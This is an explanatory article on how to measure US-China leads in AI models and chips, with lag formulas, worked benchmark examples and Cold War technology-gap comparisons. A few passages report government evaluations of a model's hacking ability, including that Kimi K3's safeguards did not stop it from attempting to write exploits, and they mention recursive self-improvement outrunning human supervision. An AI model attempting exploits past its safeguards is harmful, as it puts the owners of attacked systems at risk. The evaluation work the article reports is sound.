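# How to define and measure a lead in AI when models and chips advance at different rates

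## What it can mean to be ahead in AI

A lead in artificial intelligence (AI) is an advantage that one developer or country has over another, either in how well its AI systems perform or in the means of building them. People mostly state it as a number of months or years. The comparison that gets the most attention is between the United States and China, whose companies build the strongest systems.

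In late 2026, that comparison gives different answers for models and chips. Chinese AI models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, usually come out some months behind American ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared scores on December 3 and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, stood about where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had stood three months earlier. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) likewise described China as "lagging by just a few months". Chinese AI chips, the processors that do the calculations for these models, come out years behind. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) of the research institute Epoch AI put Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, about four years behind the American company Nvidia.

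The two figures are calculated in much the same way, by counting the time since the leader first had something as good as what the follower has today. Both can be correct, since models and chips are different products and a Chinese developer can train its models on imported chips. The difficulty is knowing which measure of a lead answers which question. A legislator voting on export controls and a laboratory director wondering whether there is time for more safety tests may both ask how far ahead the United States is, and they may need different answers.

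### Models, training runs and benchmarks

An AI model is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. The developer starts with arbitrary values and adjusts them repeatedly until the model does well on the data and tasks it meets. This whole process is called a training run. The frontier is the best performance that any model has reached by a given date. A training run at the frontier uses tens of thousands of AI chips, according to Somala and Bye.

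Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, divides training into two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a large amount of text, and the developer tracks its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards success, which teaches it to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant. Because loss doesn't measure what the model learns in the second stage, a developer could be ahead in loss but behind in the finished product. Outsiders can seldom check, since laboratories rarely share such data, as Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, notes.

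Outsiders can compare only the models that developers release. The two main kinds are open-weight and closed. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters and lets customers send requests to its own computers. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves the term "open source" for models that come with their training data and code as well as the parameters.

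Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu, three of the best-known Chinese developers, publish their models' weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep their leading models closed. Comparisons of open with closed models are therefore often used to compare China with the United States, as Raschka's is in the opening example. The two comparisons match only loosely, since OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025 and Epoch AI's model database lists Qwen3-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, as closed. Raschka also cautions that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case a lead in released models would be weak evidence of the lead inside the companies.

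The scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the results, so that different models face the same test. The results depend heavily on which tasks are in the set. Kimi K3, an earlier model that Moonshot released on July 16, 2026, beat OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models in tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website that visitors see) run by the evaluator Arena. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took its headline from the reaction.

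A week later, two government testing bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported on how well the same model could hack (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They used ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 real security flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. It records how far a model gets, from causing a crash to running code of its choosing on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 never reached that last stage, while the strongest models reached it on 20 flaws on average. The institutes also tested models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5.

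Within about a week, one model ranked ahead of its American rivals at building web pages and well behind them at breaking into computers. The institutes ran only some of their tests and called the results preliminary, but the differences are large. They make the Axios headline look too broad, because a ranking in front-end coding doesn't measure other skills.

Two precautions make benchmark results easier to trust. One is to keep the questions secret, because public questions may end up in the training data, and a high score may then reflect memory more than ability. When CAISI, the American institute, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, it used nine benchmarks in five domains and made sure that two of them were free of such contamination. The other precaution is to combine many benchmarks, as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* does. It produces a single scale of capability on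 which one can compare models from different years.

### Chips and hardware generations

An AI chip is a processor built to do the enormous number of simple calculations that training and running a model require. Epoch AI explains in the longer report behind Somala and Bye's article that the term can mean either a single piece of silicon, called a die, or the complete package that a customer buys. The package contains one or more logic dies, which do the calculations, alongside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which hold the data and feed it to the logic dies fast enough to keep them busy. A designer can raise performance by packing transistors (the tiny switches that do the calculations) more densely, making the dies larger, or putting more of them in one package. Faster memory also helps because logic dies spend less time idle, waiting for data.

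Designing and making an AI chip usually involves several companies. Nvidia designs its chips and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates them. Huawei relies on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, to fabricate its designs, and both Nvidia and Huawei need memory from other suppliers. A lead in chips may therefore be in design, manufacturing or memory, and a company can be strong in one but short of another.

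Chip makers sell their designs in successive generations. Nvidia's current sequence runs from Blackwell through Rubin to Feynman, which Epoch AI expects in 2028. Calling one company "two generations behind" another is imprecise because generations differ both in length and in how much performance they add. Companies also change release dates. In September 2026, Huawei brought the release of its next AI chip forward by nine months (Cooter, 2026, *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster*).

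The capacity to train a model depends on how many chips are available as well as how well each one performs. Multiplying the two gives compute, the amount of calculation available. Epoch AI counts compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a design from 2022) that would in theory supply the same amount of calculation. The conversion leaves out memory, software and the connections between chips, all of which affect how much work gets done in practice.

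### Why models and chips improve at different rates

New models appear every few weeks or months. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, GPT-5.1 on November 13 and GPT-5.2 on December 11, according to Epoch AI's database. The field as a whole releases models more often than any one company does. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, lists three leading American models released 7, 37 and 49 days before Kimi K3. In China, Zhipu released three versions of GLM-5 between February and August 2026, according to Lambert.

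This pace is possible because a new model does not require a new factory, or even new chips. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and an updated version that May. A developer with a good idea for the second stage of training can apply it to an existing model on its existing machines.

A better chip has to wait for more steps than a better model does. The design takes time and assumes a manufacturing process that must exist before anyone can ship the chip. Nvidia's Feynman chips, for instance, depend on TSMC's next major process, which TSMC aims to have in production by 2028. The process in turn depends on lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns on silicon. US export controls keep the most advanced of these machines out of China, and Chinese firms have not yet built their own. A delay at any step holds up every later step, and the design company can do only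 so much to shorten it with money or talent.

A follower one step behind is therefore weeks or months behind in models, and often a year or more behind in chips. This explains part of the difference between three months and four years. It can't explain all of it, because frontier models need a great deal of compute, and one would expect a country with much weaker chips to fall behind in models too unless its developers had some way to compensate.

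### What to count

The most direct measure of a lead is the score gap, the difference in measured performance between leader and follower on one date. Release decisions depend on scores, usually the score for one dangerous skill. Before a developer publishes a model's weights, it needs to know what a criminal could do with the model, because nobody can recall the copies afterward. Knowing how many months the model trails the frontier helps little with that decision. UK AISI and CAISI found, for example, that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits.

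Anyone considering a pause needs to measure a lead in time. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should slow down so that safety work can keep up, and that they can do so without giving up the American lead. According to Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, Amodei also argues that democracies can slow only by the amount of their lead over projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party. A lead in index points would have to be converted into months before anyone could use it to decide how long such a slowdown may last.

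Two developers with equal scores today will be in different positions a year from now if they are improving at different rates. A speed limit on AI development would have to control this rate of improvement. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists such a limit among the five principles for legislation that Amodei proposed in November. The limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors too fast for people to supervise. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limiting the level that models reach instead. Under his proposal, which Kaplan discusses, each laboratory would commit not to go past a certain loss until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a particular milestone.

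Compute measures the resources a developer or country has to work with. It matters most clearly when a government decides whether to let companies sell advanced chips to a rival. Because of such sales, the compute a country holds can differ from what it makes. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a dataset that tracks which countries the world's AI chips end up in. Anthropic, in a paper on American and Chinese prospects up to 2028, calls compute "the most important ingredient for developing frontier AI models". That view is widely held, but Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain from stricter controls on chip sales.

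Finally, chip output is the number and performance of the chips a country's own industry can produce. This measure is relevant to controls on manufacturing equipment and memory, which work more slowly than a ban on chip sales. A sales ban reduces the compute a rival can buy this year, whereas a ban on lithography machines limits the chips it can make several years from now. In testimony to the US Senate, Chhabra (2025) grouped chips and the tools for making them as the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. But the two can be controlled separately, and assessing controls on the tools requires figures on factories and memory supply, which a count of installed chips does not include.

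Bauschard objects that all of this is too narrow. A country can also lead in robotics, manufacturing, technical education, or how widely its institutions use AI, and one country may hold some of these leads while a rival holds the others. An American model could be the best at hard mathematics while Chinese factories and hospitals use AI more than American ones do. Bauschard argues that a lead matters only where it changes what one side can do to the other, for example when one country can attack a rival's infrastructure and the rival cannot detect the attack or recover from it.

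This is a good objection to inferring military dominance from a leaderboard rank, since drones need minerals, factories and trained crews as well as software. It is weaker when the worry is losing control of the most capable systems. That danger would come from the frontier models themselves, so a country's strength in manufacturing or education would be little help in judging how close the danger is.

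## Turning a gap in score into a gap in time

To convert a ten-point lead into months, one has to divide it by the rate at which scores are rising, and the answer depends on whether one uses the leader's rate or the follower's. The size of a point is itself a convention. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), for example, uses a statistical method from educational testing, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150.

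### Backward and forward lag

If A is the leader and B is the follower, the score gap is A's score minus B's. The backward lag is the time since A had B's current score. The forward lag is the time B will need to reach A's current score.

Most published figures are backward lags. For example, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking skills by six to seven months in October 2026. Anyone with a list of scores and release dates can calculate a backward lag, because the leader and the follower have both already reached the score being compared. A forward lag is a forecast and, as scaling01 points out, depends on assumptions about the follower's future compute and talent, and about how much AI itself will speed up the work.

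If A and B each improve along a straight line, both lags have simple formulas. Suppose A gains rA points a year, B gains rB points a year, and A is now G points ahead. At a time x years ago, A's score was rA × x points lower than it is today. It equaled B's present score when rA × x was exactly G, so

backward lag = G / rA

After another y years, B will have gained rB × y points. It reaches A's present score when rB × y equals G, so

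forward lag = G / rB

The score gap changes by rA − rB points a year. Dividing that by rA gives the change in the backward lag, which is 1 − rB/rA years per year. Dividing it by rB gives the change in the forward lag, which is rA/rB − 1 years per year.

If a leader scores 160 and gains 20 points a year, and a follower scores 150 and gains 15, the 10-point gap is half a year of the leader's progress and two thirds of a year of the follower's.

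| | Now | One year later |
|---|---|---|
| A's score | 160 | 180 |
| B's score | 150 | 165 |
| Score gap | 10 points | 15 points |
| Backward lag | 6 months | 9 months |
| Forward lag | 8 months | 12 months |

The backward lag grows by 1 − 15/20 = 0.25 years each year, which is the three months in the table. If the two rates were equal, the lags would be equal and constant.

The forward lag of 8 months is the time B needs to reach 160. A will have improved by then, and at these rates B never draws level with it. If B were gaining 25 points a year, it would reach 160 in about five months but need two years to draw level with A. People use "catch up" to mean either reaching a fixed score or drawing level, so a forecast that China will catch up in five months may be compatible with an American lead that lasts two years.

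The forward lag on one date is the backward lag on a later date, whether or not progress follows a straight line. Both lags measure the time between the leader reaching a score and the follower reaching it, but the forward lag is recorded at the date the leader reached the score, and the backward lag at the date the follower did. For example, when B reaches 160 eight months from now, the backward lag will be 8 months, because A will have passed 160 eight months earlier.

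### When the frontier speeds up

In practice, the leader's rate of progress has changed. Epoch AI took the ECI scores of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, kept the 17 that had set a new record, and fitted two straight lines that met at a single date. Of the 5,000 dates it tried, April 8, 2024 fit best. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before then and by 15.5 points a year afterward, an acceleration of about 90 percent.

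A lead of 10 points therefore equaled 14.4 months at the earlier pace and equals 7.8 months at the later one. Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals are 6 to 11 points a year for the first period and 13 to 18 for the second, so a 10-point lead could have equaled 11 to 20 months before the change and about 7 to 9 months after it. The date of the acceleration is less certain than the acceleration itself, and the interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024.

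A follower that stayed exactly 10 points behind the leader throughout would have had a backward lag of 14.4 months in April 2024. Half a year later the lag would have been 9.3 months, because part of it still reached back into the slower period, and by the end of the year it would have settled at 7.8 months. It would be accurate to say that the follower had nearly halved its lag, even though it was no closer in points. To keep the gap at 10 points, the follower would have had to speed up as much as the leader did.

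If only the leader speeds up, the two lags diverge. Suppose A doubles its pace to 40 points a year while B stays at 15. A year later A is at 200 and B is at 165, a score A passed six or seven weeks into the year. The backward lag is 10.5 months, only slightly more than the 9 months it would have been without the acceleration, but the forward lag is 28 months instead of 12. A backward lag can grow by at most one month per month, which happens when the follower makes no progress, while a forward lag has no such limit. Someone who watches only the backward lag will be slow to notice that a leader is pulling further ahead.

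A doubling of this kind may already have happened at Anthropic. METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined the company in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the website Globaia, the assessment led to an estimate that progress there had about doubled. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

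The rate also depends on what one measures. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. On those three, reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before they answer) improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, WeirdML, gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A single straight line, meaning a constant rate of improvement, fitted its results best. The three measures that showed acceleration lean toward programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and developers can easily train models on them, so it would be unsafe to use the ECI's rate to convert a gap in legal writing, for example, into months.

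Even on the ECI, the rate depends a little on the method. In September 2026 Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning models and other models, and found rates of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. At 14 points a year, a 10-point lead equals 8.6 months.

### Releases come in steps

The formulas assume that scores rise continuously, but a developer's best score stays flat until its next release and then jumps. A follower's score will nearly always fall between the scores of two of the leader's models, so there is no date when the leader had exactly that score.

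One solution is to use the date of the leader's first model that scored at least as high as the follower's. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (GitHub user yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the time from the earliest date on which any proprietary model had an equal or higher score to the follower's release date. By this rule, GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026, was 3.4 months behind, because GPT-5.4 had already reached the same score of 51 on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The rule tends to understate the lag, because the leader may have been capable of that score well before it released a model that exceeded it. Using the leader's closest lower-scoring model instead tends to overstate the lag, because the leader may not have been capable of the follower's score until well after that model's release.

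The choice of whether to match a follower's model to the next model above or below it in score matters mainly when releases are infrequent. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 set a record of 126.2 in March 2023, and no model beat it until Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 on February 29, 2024. Suppose a follower had released a model with a score of 126.3 two weeks later. It would have been two weeks behind if matched to Claude 3 Opus and twelve months behind if matched to GPT-4.

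The third option is to fit a line to the scores of the leader's record-setting models and find the date when the line passes the follower's score. For the imaginary model of March 2024, Epoch AI's line for non-reasoning models gives a gap of about six months. scaling01 prefers this method because it treats both sides alike and shows whether the gap is growing or shrinking, but concedes that the result depends on the type of curve and that a smooth curve can hide a real break in the trend.

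A fitted line can also be some distance from the actual frontier. When Claude 3 Opus came out, the line was at 129.2, almost three points above the best existing model, and at the pace of the time a three-point gain took more than five months. The line for reasoning models has been closer to the frontier. Epoch AI fitted it to releases up to June 2026, and extending it to mid-September gives 165.8. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists that month's leading model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at 166.

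How often a laboratory releases models can distort the rate as well as the date. A laboratory that splits one advance across three releases adds three points to the chart where a rival adds one, and the fitted line may then make it look faster. To address this, Epoch AI also ran its analysis on daily values, drawing straight lines between successive records, and reached the same main conclusions.

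### The case of Kimi K3

In July 2026 scaling01 used all three methods on Moonshot's Kimi K3, then the best Chinese model. Epoch AI had not yet published an ECI score for it, so scaling01 calculated one from available benchmark results and got 155.5. That score was above OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, released on February 5, and below its GPT-5.4 Pro, released on March 5. Kimi K3 was released on July 16, so its backward lag was 5.29 months to GPT-5.3 Codex and 4.37 months to GPT-5.4 Pro. Fitted trends gave a longer estimate of 6.08 months.

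Epoch AI later published a higher score, 157.3, which is still between the scores of the same two OpenAI models, so the range of 4.37 to 5.29 months is unchanged. Epoch AI's trend line passed 157.3 around February 10, which makes the lag about 5.1 months. The formula gives the same answer. The line was at 163.4 on July 16, and dividing the 6.1-point gap by the unrounded slope of 14.2 points a year gives 0.43 years.

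Reporting these lags to a decimal place overstates their precision. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for Kimi K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which corresponds to lags of 7.3 and 3.1 months even if the trend line is treated as exact. The uncertainty in a single model's score is therefore larger than the disagreement among the three methods. The lag also depends on the choice of scale. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 found a lag of only 1.22 to 1.61 months between adjacent models.

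For the forward lag, scaling01 estimated when a Chinese model would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched on April 7. Mythos Preview had no official ECI score either, so scaling01 estimated it at 161. The trend line for Chinese models reaches 161 on March 7, 2027, eleven months after the launch, with a 90 percent range of 8.7 to 14.4 months. The true uncertainty is wider because this range treats the score of 161 as exact, while scaling01's own interval for it was 158 to 166. Those eight points amount to more than half a year of progress at the frontier's recent pace.

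The eleven months and the six months cover different periods, so comparing them doesn't show that looking forward nearly doubles the lag. The eleven months start in April, when Mythos Preview came out, and the six months end in July, when Kimi K3 came out. For someone who asked in July how long China would need to reach 161, the better figure is the wait from July 16 to March 7, which is a little under eight months.

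Mythos Preview did not change the backward lag between adjacent models, as scaling01 notes, because Kimi K3 scored far below it. The lag would still have been 4.37 to 5.29 months if Anthropic had launched a model twice as far ahead.

scaling01 also fitted lines to individual laboratories, and these give an earlier date. Moonshot's line reaches 161 on December 23, 2026, and Zhipu's on December 31. These forecasts conflict with the national one, since China's best model can't arrive at 161 later than Moonshot's does. The likely reason is that the lines for the two fast-improving laboratories put more weight on recent gains. I would trust the range from December to March more than any one date in it.

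How fast the lag grows also depends heavily on which laboratories one compares. By scaling01's estimates, Moonshot was gaining 13.8 points a year, OpenAI 14.3 and Anthropic 25. By the formula 1 − rB/rA, Moonshot's backward lag would grow by less than half a month a year against OpenAI and by more than five months a year against Anthropic. Much of Anthropic's rate comes from a single model, Mythos Preview. Without it, Anthropic's rate falls to 18.1 points a year, and Moonshot's lag would grow by about three months a year.

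Extending a line through past lags is even riskier. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) did this for open-weight models in mid-2026 and projected that the gap would shrink to zero on the date in its title. Raschka's comparison on that date put the best open-weight model about three months behind. Doubleword had cautioned that the line came from a single benchmark. A lag also doesn't keep falling just because it has fallen before. It reaches zero only if the follower keeps improving faster than the leader until it catches up.

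### Gaps that have not closed yet

Because single comparisons are so uncertain, analysts often average many of them. Epoch AI, for instance, found that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average since 2023. Such an average can mislead if it leaves out gaps that have not yet closed.

An analyst who measures how long the follower takes to match recent frontier models, but counts only the levels it has already matched, will get an answer that is too short. If the leader reached a set of levels six months ago, any that the follower has matched took it six months at most. The levels that will take it a year are missing from the average because it hasn't matched them yet.

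A and B show the size of the effect. During the year in the table, A rises from 160 to 180, and B takes 8 to 12 months to match each level, with an average of 10. But by the end of the year, B has only reached 165. The gaps that have closed by then lasted 8 to 9 months, with an average of 8.5. That average leaves out the most recent levels, which have the longest gaps.

Something similar happened with the first reasoning models. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 135.8 in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed that score 4.3 months later, on January 20, 2025. But in December OpenAI had released o1, which scored 142.7. When R1 came out, the gap at o1's level was only five weeks old and still open. No Chinese model closed it until July 2025, after 7.2 months. An average of closed gaps calculated in January would have included the 4.3-month gap but not this longer one.

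The solution is to date each gap by the follower's release. The 4.3-month gap is then dated January 2025 and the 7.2-month gap July 2025. The length of every gap is known on the date it closes, so no data are missing and later events can't change the figure. An analyst can therefore compare today's lag with last year's on equal terms. However, this measures how long the gaps now closing have lasted, rather than how long the present gaps will last. This is the backward lag again, so it also reacts slowly when the leader pulls away.

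Measuring only on release days introduces a smaller bias, because the follower's lag is shortest on those days. Between releases, its backward lag grows by a day every day. Kimi K3's lag grew from 5.1 months on July 16 to 6.7 months by September 1 because no other Chinese model had beaten its score. Epoch AI avoids this bias by averaging over every day in a period instead of every release, as it did when it estimated that open-weight models trailed by four months in early 2026.

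Open gaps are still useful as lower limits on the lag. On September 1, no Chinese model in Epoch AI's data had matched the 158.6 that GPT-5.4 Pro scored in March. That gap had been open for 5.9 months, longer than the 5.3 months Kimi K3 had taken to pass GPT-5.3 Codex. The difference between 158.6 and Kimi K3's 157.3 is well within the margin of error, so this is weak evidence that the lag was growing. It is better evidence that the lag was not shrinking rapidly, though a backward lag measured on the day of Kimi K3's release could easily have suggested that it was.

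## How technology gaps were measured in earlier races

For much of the Cold War, American analysts had to estimate how far behind the Soviet Union was in weapons, computers and jet engines. They could rarely test Soviet equipment, and they had no common set of tasks like today's AI benchmarks. They relied on evidence such as the date of an explosion, a computer on display at a trade fair or the thrust of an engine. Most of their estimates were in years, and most were backward lags, meaning the time since the United States had reached the same level.

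### Dates of first achievement

The simplest way to measure a gap is to compare the dates on which two countries first did the same thing. The United States tested an atomic bomb on July 16, 1945, and the Soviet Union did so on August 29, 1949, which put it 49 months behind. Such dates are useful because nuclear explosions and satellites are hard to hide.

| First achievement | United States | Soviet Union | Lead |
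|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb test | July 1945 | August 1949 | US, 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb test | November 1952 | August 1953 | US, 9 months |
| Satellite in orbit | January 1958 | October 1957 | USSR, 4 months |
| Long flight of an intercontinental missile | November 1958 | August 1957 | USSR, 15 months |

The length of the Soviet lag in developing the hydrogen bomb depends on the definition of success. The American device of 1952 released about 25 times as much energy as the Soviet device of 1953, but it weighed more than 70 tons, too heavy for any aircraft to carry. The Soviet device would have fitted in a bomber, but its design could not be made much more powerful. The Soviet Union first tested the more powerful two-stage design in November 1955, three years after the United States. The lag was therefore nine months if the criterion is a first device of any design, and three years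 if it is a two-stage device. If the criterion is a weapon that an aircraft could deliver, arguably there was no lag.

In the missile race, the leader depends on the event chosen. The Soviet R-7 made its first long flight 15 months before the American Atlas did. But the Atlas went on alert in the fall of 1959, a few months before the Soviet military formally accepted the R-7 into service in January 1960.

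Comparing the dates of first tests also leaves out how many bombs each country had. At the end of 1949, the United States had about 170 atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had hardly any. That difference would have mattered more to a general planning for war that year than the 49 months between the two countries' first tests.

Early computers are a similar case, because the Soviet Union had its first working machine only a year after the United States but fell far behind in production. *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979) dates the first working stored-program computer (one that keeps its instructions in memory, as modern machines do) to 1949 in Britain, 1950 in the United States and 1951 in the Soviet Union. By 1961, Soviet factories had built only a few hundred computers across all their production models, while IBM built more than 14,000 of a single series between 1960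 and 1963. Goodman describes the American lead by the middle of the decade as overwhelming.

### Matching products

A more informative approach is to take each product the follower sells and find when the leader first sold an equivalent. The US Central Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Computer Technology* (March 1985), secret at the time, did this for a whole industry. It compared the dates on which the United States and the Soviet Union first delivered civilian computer products that did the same job, and estimated the American lead separately for each kind of product.

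| Technology | American lead |
|---|---|
| Semiconductor memory | 3–5 years |
| Microprocessors (processors on one or a few chips) | 4–6 years |
| Minicomputers | 4–6 years |
| Mainframes (large general-purpose computers) | 7–8 years |
| Large software systems | 5–10 years |
| Supercomputers | at least 9 years |
| High-performance magnetic disks | about 10 years |

An American company delivered the first supercomputer in 1976, and the CIA expected no Soviet equivalent before 1985. The estimated gap was therefore at least nine years.

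One weak component can hold back a whole computer, so an average of these leads would not describe the lead in complete computers. The CIA reported that Western engineers expected slow disks to hamper any Soviet-bloc machine that ran faster than about 5 million operations a second. For users who needed both a fast computer and a lot of stored data, the ten-year lag in disks mattered more than the shorter lag in processors.

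Matching products is easiest when the follower copies the leader. Soviet engineers based many microprocessors on American ones, so the CIA could pair each copy with its original and compare the dates. The lags for nine such pairs ranged from three to seven years and averaged just over five. The measured lag still depends on which product is chosen. Three of the Soviet copies appeared in 1983, seven years after the Intel 8085, six after the 8086 and four after the 8088. The 8088 was a cheaper variant of the 8086, so its later date did not reflect an advance in Intel's abilities. The six-year lag behind the 8086, the most capable of the three, is the best measure of how far behind Soviet designers were.

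Sometimes the analyst can't be sure which product the follower copied. The Soviet SM-4 minicomputer was five years behind if it was a copy of the American PDP-11/40, and four years behind if it was a copy of the PDP-11/34A. The CIA thought the original SM-4 might have been a copy of the PDP-11/40 and that later ones were copies of the PDP-11/34A.

A lag is harder to measure when the country behind has not copied a specific machine. In 1965 the Soviet Union began producing the Ural-10 series, its first attempt at a family of computers in which a program written for a small model would also run on a larger one. IBM began producing its own such family, the System/360, at about the same time, so comparing the two by purpose would show no lag. Goodman argues that the Ural machines should be compared with IBM's older 1400 series, which came out in 1960 and 1961, because they were technically much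 closer to it. That comparison gives a lag of four or five years.

### Prototypes, production and copies

The Soviet Union and its East European allies then decided to copy the System/360. They called their version Ryad, the Russian word for "series". They built machines that followed the same instructions as IBM's and could therefore run its software, but they did not reproduce IBM's circuits. Goodman's history of the project gives several dates to compare with 1965, when IBM was starting production.

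| Stage of the Ryad project | Year | Years after 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes of a small model on display | 1971 | 6 |
| Three of seven models reported to be in production | 1973 | 8 |
| Largest model in production | 1977 | 12 |

The six-year figure is the least reliable. It compares a Soviet prototype with an American production machine, although IBM had its own prototypes before 1965. The Soviet prototype was also far from finished. The Minsk factory made a small batch and within two months took the machines back for redesign. The CIA compared first installations on both sides and put the lag at seven to eight years.

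The lag in quantity was even longer. IBM had built more than 35,000 System/360 computers by 1970, while Goodman estimated in 1979 that the Soviet bloc had only several thousand Ryads in operation. The CIA added about four years to its estimate of the mainframe lag to account for quantity, quality and value for money. This brings the lag to 11 or 12 years, but the added four are a judgment, and only the first seven or eight come from dates that others can check.

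The differences in quantity were often very large. The CIA cited an estimate that companies outside the communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller. It also noted that low output could slow technical progress. American manufacturers learned much about improving their processes from very large production runs, which quickly showed which steps caused the most faulty chips.

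Counting machines without checking their quality can make a technology gap look smaller than it is. The CIA estimated that Soviet factories had built five to ten Elbrus computers a year since 1979, while the American company Cray delivered an average of seven supercomputers a year. The numbers are similar, but the Elbrus-1 was not in the same class as Cray's machines.

Software had a different lag from hardware because it was easier to copy. The CIA estimated that a team would need one to four years to reproduce an American microprocessor, while even a novice could duplicate a program immediately. Copying the design of IBM's machines also gave the Soviet bloc access to software that, by Goodman's account, had cost IBM and its customers several billion dollars to develop. In 1975 the American company Control Data bought one of the copies, an East European Ryad, and loaded programs written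 for an IBM 360. The programs ran perfectly without any changes, according to Gilbert (1980), in *Soviet Computers and Cybernetics*.

Having the code was not enough to close the gap, however. Goodman reports that most Ryad installations had adapted few of the available application programs, partly because they received little more than half the planned memory. Copying also did not teach Soviet programmers to write large systems of their own, a skill in which the CIA put them five to ten years behind. A single figure for software would therefore not distinguish the programs a country can run from those it can create.

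Buying a factory raises a similar difficulty. In the 1970s the Soviet Union bought a complete Japanese plant for making plated-wire memory, which stores data on magnetically coated wires. The Japanese company handed it over in December 1976. A comparison of equipment would have shown almost no lag, since the plant was as good as those in Japan. But it was designed to produce 120 million bits of memory a year, and in its first 18 months it produced fewer than 8 million, less than 5 percent of its capacity for that period. The CIA's report attributes the shortfall to poor Soviet metals. The purchase was also a poor guide to the wider gap in memory, because the Japanese company stopped making this type the same year it handed over the plant.

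The longest lag in the CIA's report is for magnetic tape drives. In 1984 the best drives in the Soviet bloc stored 1,600 bits per inch, a density IBM had offered since 1966, and the CIA called this an 18-year difference. Unlike the other lags, this one is measured to the time of writing rather than to the date when the Soviet bloc first made such a drive. The lag is also long because American manufacturers rarely increased density. By the CIA's account, the next American density was in use from 1973 and the one after that was due in 1985, so the Soviet bloc was only one product step behind when the report was written.

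### Performance trends

An analyst can estimate when a product with a given performance would normally have appeared, rather than look for an exact counterpart. This is difficult because designers make trade-offs. A jet engine may be heavy because its makers are behind or because they accepted extra weight to save fuel, and comparing engines on weight alone would not distinguish the two.

Alexander and Nelson (1972), in *Measuring Technological Change*, a study for the American research organization RAND, combined several characteristics into one index. They collected data on 47 American engines from the early 1940s to the late 1960s. For most of these engines they knew when the first version had passed its qualification test, normally a 150-hour endurance run. They then used multiple regression, a statistical method that finds the weights with which several quantities together best predict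 another one. In this case the characteristics of an engine predicted its date:

index = −1187.5 + 156.2 ln(temperature) + 18.8 ln(thrust) − 26.5 ln(weight) − 20.6 ln(fuel use) + 11.7 ln(pressure) + 12 × P

The index is a date, in quarters of a year after the third quarter of 1942, and ln is the natural logarithm. Temperature is that of the gas entering the turbine, in degrees Rankine (Fahrenheit degrees counted from absolute zero). Thrust and weight are in pounds. Fuel use is the pounds of fuel the engine burns per hour for each pound of thrust, and pressure is the greatest pressure of oncoming air at which it can operate, in pounds per square foot. P is 1 for engines that drive a propeller or rotor and 0 for the rest. (The study's summary gives the last coefficient as 13.)

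Because of the logarithms, a given percentage improvement in any one characteristic moves the date by the same amount, whatever the starting value. Raising the turbine temperature by 10 percent makes an engine 3.7 years more advanced. Cutting the weight by 10 percent adds about eight months, and increasing the thrust by 10 percent adds about five.

Suppose a jet engine produces 10,000 pounds of thrust, weighs 3,000 pounds and has a turbine temperature of 2,000 degrees. It burns 0.8 pounds of fuel per hour per pound of thrust and can operate at a pressure of 1,500 pounds per square foot. The equation gives an index of 50.9, which corresponds to the spring of 1955. A rival country that qualified this engine in the spring of 1960 would be five years behind the American trend, even if no American company had built an engine quite like it.

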